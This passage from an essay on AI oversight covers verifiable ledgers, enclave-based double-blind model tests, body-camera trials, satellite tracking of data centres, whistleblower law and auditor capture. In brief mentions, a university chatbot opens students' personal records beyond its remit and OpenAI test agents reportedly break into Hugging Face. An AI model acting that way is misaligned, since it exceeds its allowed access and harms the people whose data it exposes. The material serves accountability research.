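*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for American courts that uses proofs of that kind. Judges can order technology companies to hand over customers' data, and they often seal the orders so that suspects don't find out. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, covering 57,392 accounts. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but according to MIT News, courts usually forget the orders when no charges follow. Police and prosecutors can also abuse the secrecy. A Brooklyn prosecutor was arrested in 2016, accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

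Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, had proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order. Frankle and colleagues designed a stronger version around a public append-only ledger. It works in four steps:

1. A judge who signs an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date when the seal expires. After that date anyone can ask for the order and check it against the commitment.
2. The police post a commitment to the request they send to the company, with a zero-knowledge proof that it matches a judge's order. A forged order would have no commitment to match.
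3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it gave only what the order covered.
4. At intervals, the courts publish totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, without any judge revealing an individual figure.

The fourth step uses secure multiparty computation, a way for several parties to calculate a result from figures they keep secret. Suppose one judge has signed 7 orders and another has signed 4. The first splits 7 into random numbers that add up to it, say 52, −81 and 36, and sends one to each of three higher courts. The second does the same with 4, using 10, 30 and −36. Each court adds the two numbers it received, and the results, 62, −51 and 0, add up to the total of 11 orders. No single court learns either judge's figure. The actual design uses the twelve regional courts of appeals, and the figures stay secret as long as at least one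 of the twelve protects its shares.

Frankle and colleagues measured how fast the pieces ran.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Adding figures from 1,000 judges through twelve courts | Under 20 seconds, once the shares had arrived |
| Adding figures from 300 judges directly with one another | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Counting how many judges exceeded some number of orders | Tens of minutes for large groups |
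| Producing a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking that a request matches one particular order | A few milliseconds |
| Checking that it matches one of 1,000 orders, without showing which | About a third of a second |

Each proof takes up 287 bytes. The system is easily fast enough for reports that come out once or twice a year, but the measurements come from a single computer and randomly generated figures. In MIT CSAIL (2018), the university's announcement, Judge Smith called the work a "proof of concept".

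The ledger can also reveal sensitive information through the timing and source of its entries. In a district with few orders, criminals might notice that the local judge had just posted one. The judge could instead sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of courts, but the public would then learn less. An AI testing agency would have a similar problem if it always posted many entries just before a company's new release, and could reduce it by posting in weekly batches.

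The design assumes that courts follow the rules, and it uses their orders to check the police and the companies. No court plays that role for a testing agency. The agency writes the records that outsiders want to use against it, so those records need to be compared with somebody else's.

### Testing a model that the tester cannot see

The same tools can protect secrets while a test is running. Brookings applied the term *structured transparency* loosely to California's law, but it has a more exact meaning in computer science. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) divides the problem of sharing sensitive information into five parts and illustrates them with the example of sending a letter. The last column of the table applies them to a test of an AI model.

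| Part | In a letter | In a model test |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The tester can't copy the model, and the developer can't read the questions |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out | The results contain no more than both sides agreed |
| Input verification | The signature | The model is the one the developer named |
| Output verification | The wax seal | Nobody changed the score afterwards |
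| Flow governance | A safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side can change the rules alone |

The first part usually relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip uses a secret key from the factory to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Each side checks this fingerprint before sending anything valuable to the enclave.

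*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a developer loads a model into an enclave, an auditor loads the test, and the enclave posts the signed result to a public log. Customers could later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested. The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 times slower than an ordinary graphics chip would, because its enclave had no access to one.

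Newer chips avoid most of that extra computing. Trask, Messing and colleagues (*Double Blind Evals*, 2026) put a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip. They expect the extra computing there to stay below 5 percent. Staff from AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with unpublished questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, on subjects such as weapons and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with its own secret questions. A similar trial in 2024, with the British institute and Anthropic, had used the long-obsolete GPT-2 and five sample questions.

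*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the project for Google DeepMind in August. The project is an advance, but the testers still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker work together against them, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. Google's own service checked the chip's signature, and some of the model's software was proprietary, so the testers couldn't inspect it all. AVERI knew about these limits and accepted them. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

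Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but they are still slow for large models. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, the same order that protects a random sample of files. Proving the main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens (word fragments), while the largest models have more than a trillion parameters. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) concludes that full proofs are worthwhile mainly for audits on demand rather than constant monitoring.

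Governments could submit their own AI to the same checks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a design for public agencies that score grant applications with AI. A secure enclave signs a record of each score, and the agency adds the record to an append-only log. A rejected applicant who received the record could confirm that the agency had used the approved model and scoring guide on the right file, and that nobody had altered the score. The applicant still could not tell whether the guide was fair.

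A hostile government is much harder to check than a grants office. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of overseeing AI models in use and judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state controls the building and the staff, and may be able to pressure the chip maker. Inspectors of foreign data centres would face the same problem.

### Records that were false from the start

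Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force people to log what really happened. They partly address this by having two parties record the same event. If the police send a company one request and log a different one, the company can see the mismatch and has a reason to report it, because it might look like an accomplice if it stayed silent.

If a testing agency and a developer each keep a copy of a signed report, they could check each other in the same way by posting separate commitments to it on the same day. The agency could also log each test before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials before they know the results. A logged test with no report would then stand out, and the agency would have to explain what happened.

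Neither measure works when both parties want to hide the same thing, because they could agree to log nothing or to log the same false report. Frankle and colleagues leave this case to judges, who can ask for the ledger entries when the police bring their evidence to trial. Few AI test results reach a courtroom, so the public would probably learn of such an agreement only if someone who knew about it revealed it.

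## Giving the public, journalists and employees means of observing

The person who reveals a hidden test result will usually be an employee. Outsiders can learn some things without the cooperation of the party they are watching, for example by photographing a data centre from space or testing a model that anyone can buy.

### Watching from below

Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, note that organisations film people, keep the recordings and often forbid people to film back. People who carry a camera gain a record of their own and make the watchers feel what being watched is like. Their best-known example is George Holliday's video of Los Angeles police beating Rodney King in 1991. A state jury convicted none of the officers, but a federal jury convicted two of them in 1993.

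In 2001 Mann and helpers wore cameras and screens into the streets, shops and malls of a Canadian city. Passers-by rarely minded. Shop staff often did, especially in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellery shops. Staff objected much less if the wearer seemed to have no choice. Wearers who refused to stop filming got into arguments, while those who said a contract required it, or who complained loudly to a "boss" over a headset, were usually left alone. Staff excused their own cameras similarly, by referring questions to managers, who referred them to head office, which blamed the insurers.

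These were performances rather than controlled experiments, and Mann designed both the equipment and the encounters. Still, they suggest that organisations tolerate an observer more easily if another organisation seems to have sent them, so a lone researcher who wants to probe an AI model may meet more resistance.

In a second 2004 paper, *Sousveillance*, Mann named the balance between watching and being watched "equiveillance". In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)* (2016), Mann extended the idea to machines that sense people, arguing that people and machines work well together only if people can also sense what the machine is doing. To show what happens when they can't, Mann built a light switch that took three to five seconds to respond and ignored about one press in ten. People who saw no effect pressed again and turned the light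 back off.

Voters who learn of a government's mistake many months later have a similar problem, so the switch is a good argument for prompt disclosure. The idea of balance is less helpful. Mann proposed measuring one-sided watching by the ratio of surveillance to sousveillance, for example by counting cameras, but a count doesn't measure what each side can do with its pictures. A thousand people with phones may not balance one agency that can put them all on a watch list. Mann and colleagues themselves warned that if everyone recorded everyone, the result might only serve those already in power.

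### Brin and Schneier on equal openness

Brin expects cameras to spread regardless, so he thinks the public can only decide who gets to look. *The Challenge of an Open Society*, the first chapter of his book *The Transparent Society*, describes two cities with a camera on every lamp post. In one, only the police see the pictures. In the other, anyone can view them, and can also look into police headquarters and the room where officers watch the screens. An officer in this second city arrests a shoplifter gently, knowing that strangers may be watching.

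Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replied that information is worth more to people who already have power, and compared existing power to an exponent. For example, if a citizen's exponent is 1, an agency's is 3, and each learns twice as much about the other, the citizen's information becomes twice as valuable and the agency's eight times as valuable, so equal openness widens the gap between them. Schneier concludes that forcing openness on governments is generally good and forcing it on ordinary people is generally bad.

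One of the essay's examples is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. A detective denied under oath questioning Crespo, but Crespo had secretly recorded the questioning on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective faced perjury charges.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, answered that secrets make the problem worse, because the powerful can exploit information most easily when nobody else has it. Citizens can also gain power by pooling their influence in campaign groups, and by having powerful groups such as regulators and companies watch each other. Brin also asked who would decide which people are powerful enough to watch, since the powerful would probably write the definition and exploit every exception. But he had conceded in Salon (2004) that new means of watching "may embolden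 tyrants" in the short term.

Schneier's rule is the better guide for deciding whom AI oversight should expose. A public log of everyone's chatbot conversations would help an intelligence service, which has the computers to search it, far more than it would help the people whose conversations were logged. Publishing all AI research might likewise most help whoever owns the most chips, though it would also let outsiders check safety claims.

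Brin's question about definitions is harder to answer. California's legislators chose how large a developer must be before SB 53's heavier duties apply, and they did not require the state to record its own use of frontier models. Brin is also right that citizens do better in groups. Few individuals could have sued four agencies for the White House testing framework, as Protect Democracy did. But the group got mostly blacked-out pages, because the government held the documents.

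### Two trials of police body cameras

Brin's gentle arrest assumes that people behave better when they know others may see them. Police body cameras have let researchers test this.

*The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) reports the first randomised trial of these cameras, in Rialto, California, a city of about 100,000 people. For a year from February 2012, the researchers randomly assigned 988 patrol shifts, worked by 54 front-line officers, to have cameras or not. On camera shifts, officers were to record nearly every encounter and tell people they were filming.

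| | Year before the trial | Shifts with cameras | Shifts without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shifts | Not part of the trial | 489 | 499 |
| Incidents of force | 67 | 8 | 17 |
| Complaints from the public | 24 | 2 | 1 |

Use of force fell by more than 60 percent from the year before, and complaints fell by almost 90 percent. The randomised comparison between shifts gives weaker support. Officers used force about twice as often on shifts without cameras, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.8 times as often, so chance could explain the difference. The difference was statistically significant in a second calculation, which used incidents per contact with the public. Complaints were too rare to show any difference between the shifts.

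Force also fell when officers had no cameras. The half of the shifts without cameras had 17 incidents, whereas an even split of the previous year's 67 would put about 34 in each half. Ariel and colleagues think officers carried their new habits from one shift to the next. They acknowledge that officers, who write the reports of force themselves, may instead have reported less of it. One of the three researchers, William Farrar, was Rialto's police chief.

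Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial, which randomly assigned cameras to individual officers (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, 2017). The journal version, *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (2019), covers 2,224 officers and reports very small, statistically insignificant effects on force and complaints. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* adds that the same was true of every other outcome, including charging decisions. Two of the three researchers worked for the city or its police, who had bought the cameras and would have wanted the trial to show a benefit.

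Several things could explain the difference:

- Rialto's result rests on 25 incidents, and small trials often produce large effects that later ones do not repeat.
- Rialto's chief was running the experiment, and the officers knew it.
- Washington's police had already tightened their rules on force under an agreement with the Justice Department in 2001, so cameras may have had less left to improve.
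- Officers with and without cameras in Washington often went to the same incidents, which could have hidden a real effect.

Washington's trial deserves more weight because it was larger, though its researchers limited their conclusion to similar places. Later studies are mixed. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a 2020 review of 30 evaluations, found it still uncertain whether cameras reduce force. *Body-worn Cameras*, on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions site, rates one Australian programme as having negative effects on both force and complaints.

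### Who controls the footage

Body cameras are a weak test of sousveillance because the police own them. Officers usually decide when to switch them on, and the department stores the video and decides when anyone else may see it. In a 2016 analysis of ten trials, Ariel and other researchers found that force fell by 37 percent where officers kept to the recording rules and rose by 71 percent where officers chose when to record. Differences in officers' discretion may therefore explain why trials of the same device could give different results. But officers may have switched cameras on because they expected trouble, so the analysis doesn't prove that discretion caused the increase in force.

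In October 2014 a Chicago officer shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald sixteen times. Police reported that McDonald had threatened officers with a knife. A police car's camera had filmed McDonald walking away, but the city withheld the video for 13 months, until a judge ordered its release in a journalist's lawsuit. Prosecutors charged the officer with murder on the day the city released the video.

After Minneapolis police killed George Floyd in May 2020, their first statement described a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, a 17-year-old bystander, posted a phone video within hours. Officers at the scene wore body cameras, but the public did not see the footage for more than two months.

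Cameras may therefore do more to expose misconduct than to prevent it, and they expose it much sooner when the police don't hold the only copy. Logs that an AI company or agency keeps of its own conduct have the same weakness as police body cameras if its staff can pause the logging or delay the release of the logs.

### Tracking data centres from outside

Anyone can buy satellite pictures, and a large AI data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research group, opened a public database of the largest American sites in November 2025. Its staff combine satellite images with building permits and company statements. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat a site can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use.

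Suppose a site's cooling can handle 140 megawatts, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. The site can run about 100,000 chips. If each does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they could reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. An outsider could tell that the site is capable of training a model covered by the law, but not whether it has.

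Outside observers can also check what officials say. In spring 2025 the mayor of Memphis said that Elon Musk's company xAI was running only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at its data centre there. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit, published aerial thermal images showing that 33 were hot. Only a regulator could act on the images. In July the county health department gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

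This method works on governments as well as companies. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used commercial images to find about 120 apparent missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert, which Beijing had not announced. A state that built a huge AI cluster at a military base would also have trouble hiding it from the public. Smaller clusters would be easier to hide. MIRI's draft treaty would begin to apply at sixteen chips, which would use only about 22 kilowatts and fit in an ordinary room.

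Governments can also restrict access to satellite images. In October 2001, as it began bombing Afghanistan, the United States bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. Researchers who want to watch a powerful government's data centres should therefore buy images from companies in several countries and keep their own archives.

### Testing models after release

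Independent tests of AI products have a better record of changing behaviour than body cameras do. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The software was wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the companies again about a year later, the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points at all three. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test did not cover, had error rates of 31 and 23 percent for the same group.

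The researchers chose the photographs, kept the results and named the three companies without needing anyone's permission, although the study was not a randomised trial and the companies could have tuned their software to the published test.

Outsiders can also check whether the model a company tested is the one it released. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on a popular public leaderboard. Users who downloaded the model noticed that it behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard, which turned out to be a version tuned for conversation. The public version later came 32nd. Downloadable models are the easiest to check this way because the company cannot alter or withdraw a copy that a researcher already has.

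Researchers who test a model over the internet depend more on the company. Many companies forbid attempts to get round safeguards in their terms of use, and companies can suspend a researcher's account. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", under which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. This promise would be more useful if it were a legal duty and an independent body decided who had acted in good faith, because companies have a conflict of interest when they judge their critics.

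Tests after release also come too late for problems that arise during development. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) describes a university chatbot that was meant to answer general questions but had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the problem and made no official record of it, and no rule required one. August wants independent audits to cover testing environments as well as finished products.

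Most government AI is not on sale, so outsiders can rarely test it. One exception was the software that Rotterdam used to pick welfare recipients for fraud checks. After records requests from journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED*, officials handed over the model itself, so the journalists could run it on invented people. They found that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke poor Dutch, and published their investigation in 2023, two years after the city stopped using the software. A law could require agencies to give accredited researchers the same access while a system is still deciding people's cases.

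### Employees who speak out

Employees can see things that satellites and customers cannot. August notes that teams inside OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face. But employees have more to lose than other observers. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after the report. A month later, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies pointed out in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

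California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who disclose that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

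The protection is narrow in three ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The employee may tell only the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, which excludes journalists and outside evaluators.

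The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 is broader. It has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can report to their employer or go straight to an authority. They may also go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Once they show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had another good reason for what it did.

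Under the directive, national authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally tell the sender within three months what they have done. California's emergency office has no such obligation. The directive's deadlines don't apply to the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, because it is not a national authority. The AI Office opened its own anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive also leaves classified information to national law, so it does little to help someone who works on a secret military system.

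American civil servants have an advantage over employees of AI companies, because the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 lets most of them tell the press about lawbreaking or a serious danger to public safety, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. A scientist at CAISI could therefore reveal that officials had suppressed an alarming result, but could not disclose the developer's trade secrets. Staff of intelligence agencies must report to inspectors general or congressional committees instead. The office that investigates retaliation against civil servants is part of the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed its head in February 2025.

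### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

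The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the way the dismissals were communicated had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a reasonable rule about secrets while raising a real danger. A company has to be able to limit what its staff tell evaluators, or it will stop letting evaluators in. But if it can decide afterwards that a conversation went too far, careful employees will tell evaluators as little as possible.

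SB 53 might not help the three even if their account is correct, because the act does not protect disclosures to METR. Legislators could extend the protection to disclosures made to accredited evaluators. Companies and evaluators could also agree in writing, before an assessment starts, which staff may speak freely and about what. After a dismissal, an independent reviewer could then compare the employee's messages with that agreement and publish a finding without revealing the secrets.

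### Citizens who report treaty breaches

Arms control thinkers once hoped to give everyone the role that whistleblower laws give employees. Seymour Melman's *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958) included a study of "inspection by the people". Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, took up the idea in the 1990s. He wanted a treaty banning nuclear weapons to require every member state to pass a law making it citizens' right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Citizens' reports would help because inspectors cannot visit every building, and making a bomb requires engineers, builders and drivers who might report it.

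The case of Mordechai Vanunu shows how much such a law would have to change. Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant, gave photographs of it to *The Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Israel is a democracy with a free press. In a dictatorship, a person who reports a secret weapons project may endanger their whole family, and a law that promises protection would do little if the courts obey the government.

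News from closed states therefore tends to come through exiles. An Iranian opposition group abroad revealed the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and inspectors later confirmed this. But exiles can also lie. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, and the United States cited his claim in its case for invading in 2003. Reports from citizens are better used as a reason to inspect than as proof.

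An AI treaty would have the same difficulty. Suppose the United States and China each run a forbidden project with 500 staff, and each American employee has a 1 percent chance of reporting it while each Chinese employee has a 0.01 percent chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one person reports is over 99 percent in the United States and about 5 percent in China. Both countries would have accepted the same duty, but only the United States would be likely to get caught, so it would have little reason to rely on such a clause and China would have little reason to object to it.

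The chance that someone working on a secret project reports it also depends on how many people the project needs. If AI systems take over most of the research, a project might need only 20 people, and that chance would drop to about 18 percent even in the United States.

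## Keeping regulators and auditors independent

When few people work on a secret project, the public depends mostly on the officials and auditors who have legal access to it. Even if they see everything, they may report too little because somebody has influence over them. Capture occurs when an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of the regulated industry or of those in political power.

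### Capture by industry and capture by politicians

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often welcome regulation because it can keep competitors out of their market. A rule may be worth millions to one company but only pennies to each customer, so the company will pay lobbyists to shape it. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), think people allege capture too easily. They ask for evidence that a policy departs from the public interest and that industry pressure caused this, since a regulator who sides with a company may think the company is right.

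Politicians can capture an agency too. President Nixon wanted a strong economy before the 1972 election and pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to loosen monetary policy. In 2006, the economist Burton Abrams documented this pressure using White House tapes. The Federal Reserve did loosen policy, though it is hard to say how much Nixon's pressure influenced the decision.

Measures that protect a regulator from capture by politicians can make capture by companies more likely, and vice versa. A fixed term and a guaranteed income protect an agency's head from the president, but fewer elected politicians can then step in if the agency grows too friendly with companies. Putting a minister in charge lets voters punish a lax regulator, but it also lets the minister spare a friend's company or harass a critic's. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, is so close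 to the White House that a few officials could stop its reports.

Limits on staff moves have the same drawback. Barring officials from industry jobs for two years after they leave gives them less reason to please a future employer, but it also means dismissal would harm them more, so they have a stronger incentive to please their current employer.

### How overseers come to depend on others

Regulators often rely on companies for information. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Late in the design, Boeing gave an automatic system more power to push the plane's nose down, and key FAA officials did not know. The system contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. AI testers face a similar problem, because developers know far more about their models than testers do and mostly decide what testers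 can see.

The evidence is mixed on whether staff movement between government and the private sector leads to favouritism. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But an official can impress future employers by being tough. In 2015 Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers hoping to move to private practice generally enforced the law more aggressively, although some groups seemed to go easier. Such moves are common in AI testing. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American centre, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for the British institute. Neither move is evidence of favouritism, and a ban on such moves would exclude many of the few people able to test a frontier model.

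A regulator's funding affects its independence most when the firms that pay it can switch to another regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the lenders it supervised, which could often switch regulators by changing their charter. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007 and nearly collapsed within a year. Congress later abolished the office.

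Overseers can also become timid for fear of losing access to information. Carmen Segarra examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which dismissed her in 2012. She said supervisors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But Segarra had secretly recorded meetings, and in one a colleague worried that hard questions would discourage Goldman from disclosing information in future.

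### Letting public interest groups into the room

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's 1991 article *Tripartism* proposed, as a remedy, adding a public interest group as a third party to the dealings between regulator and company. The group would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the other two, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

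Their argument starts from a game by the political scientist John Scholz. A company can comply with the law or evade it, and a regulator can enforce the law flexibly or strictly. The payoffs might be as follows, using invented numbers and listing the company's first.

| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Company evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If a company and a regulator meet only once, the company does better by evading, no matter what the regulator does, and the regulator does better by being strict, so each scores 1. If they deal with each other for years, each can punish the other's bad behaviour in the next round, and both can settle on a score of 3.

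Regulatory capture undermines this arrangement. Suppose the company gives up 1 to provide officials with favours, such as the prospect of jobs, that are worth 4 to them. If the company evades oversight and the officials look away, each side gets 4. Both prefer this to honest cooperation, and only the public is worse off.

Suppose a public interest group has a 50 percent chance of spotting the evasion in the regulator's files and can win a penalty of 4 in court. The expected penalty of 2 leaves the company with 2 from evasion, less than the 3 it earns by complying honestly, so it has no reason to buy the officials. The group needs both the files and the right to sue to impose that expected loss, but it doesn't have to make the officials more honest.

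An overzealous group could do harm by suing whenever a regulator forgave an honest mistake, which would end the flexible cooperation. Including the group in discussions helps because it can hear why the regulator was lenient. A similar arrangement has worked on a small scale in the Australian state of Victoria. Since 1985, workers' elected safety representatives there have been able to order an employer to fix a hazard, and the employer can ask a government inspector to review the order.

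Companies can capture public interest groups too, through donations, jobs or flattering access. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to make the group's position contestable, so that a rival could replace a group that had become too friendly. If three groups could each sue, and a company had a 30 percent chance of capturing each one, it would capture all three less than 3 percent of the time. This assumes that the groups are independent of each other, which is doubtful in AI, where a small circle of donors supports much of the field. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on the funders of AVERI, the auditing nonprofit that helped test a Google model in an enclave. They included Fathom (a nonprofit that promotes private verification), an AI insurance company, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though not executives. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, said the employees "would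 love to see more accountability", which may well be true, but they may also own shares in the companies that AVERI wants to audit.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in workplace safety. Letting three groups see everything a regulator sees would give spies three more targets. It would be more realistic to let the groups see a log of the files, kept by a reviewer with a security clearance. The groups could then sue to obtain any of the files, or to make the regulator act on a finding it had ignored.

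### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from Gujarat, an Indian state with severe industrial pollution. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. A plant could buy a favourable report for as little as $200 to $300, even though an auditing firm could lose its licence for a false report and could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The average plant paid less than an honest audit cost, so some auditors probably never took the measurements.

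Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system. The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
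- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the rechecks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors' reports differed most from the rechecks on soot and dust from boilers. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, but the colleges found that 59 percent did.

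| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just inside the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" results over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 points | About 5 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the arrangement rather than from better auditors.

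The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with nearly all of the measurable improvement in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, many of which stayed above the limits. Those plants risked the most severe punishment, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. The average fall is partly due to a few plants that were very dirty under the old system, and it shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the analysis caps the top 1 percent of readings.

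Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped just when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the state regulator took part in the study from the start, which probably made the rechecks easier to run than they would be under a reluctant agency.

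### What would carry over to AI

Random assignment is unusual in protecting against capture by both companies and governments. If a public lottery matches auditors with developers, a company cannot choose a friendly auditor, and a minister cannot send a hostile one to a company that has criticised the government. Politicians could still influence which auditors enter the lottery, so someone other than a minister should decide who qualifies.

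Rechecks of AI audits would need a different design. In Gujarat, an auditor who faked ten readings had an 89 percent chance of a recheck on at least one. An AI auditor who signs one report a year would have a 20 percent chance of a recheck, and might risk it. A second team could instead recheck part of every report. If an auditor had softened 10 of 50 findings and the team repeated a random 10, it would pick at least one softened finding 92 percent of the time. This works for tests that anyone with access can run again, but less well for judgements on which honest evaluators disagree, such as how much AI has accelerated a company's research.

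A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the trial, but very few organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team.

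Finally, audits changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator acted on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the same point about METR's work at Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared that work to bank supervision, but Karpf notes that METR cannot impose serious penalties as bank supervisors can.

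### Who should choose and pay AI auditors

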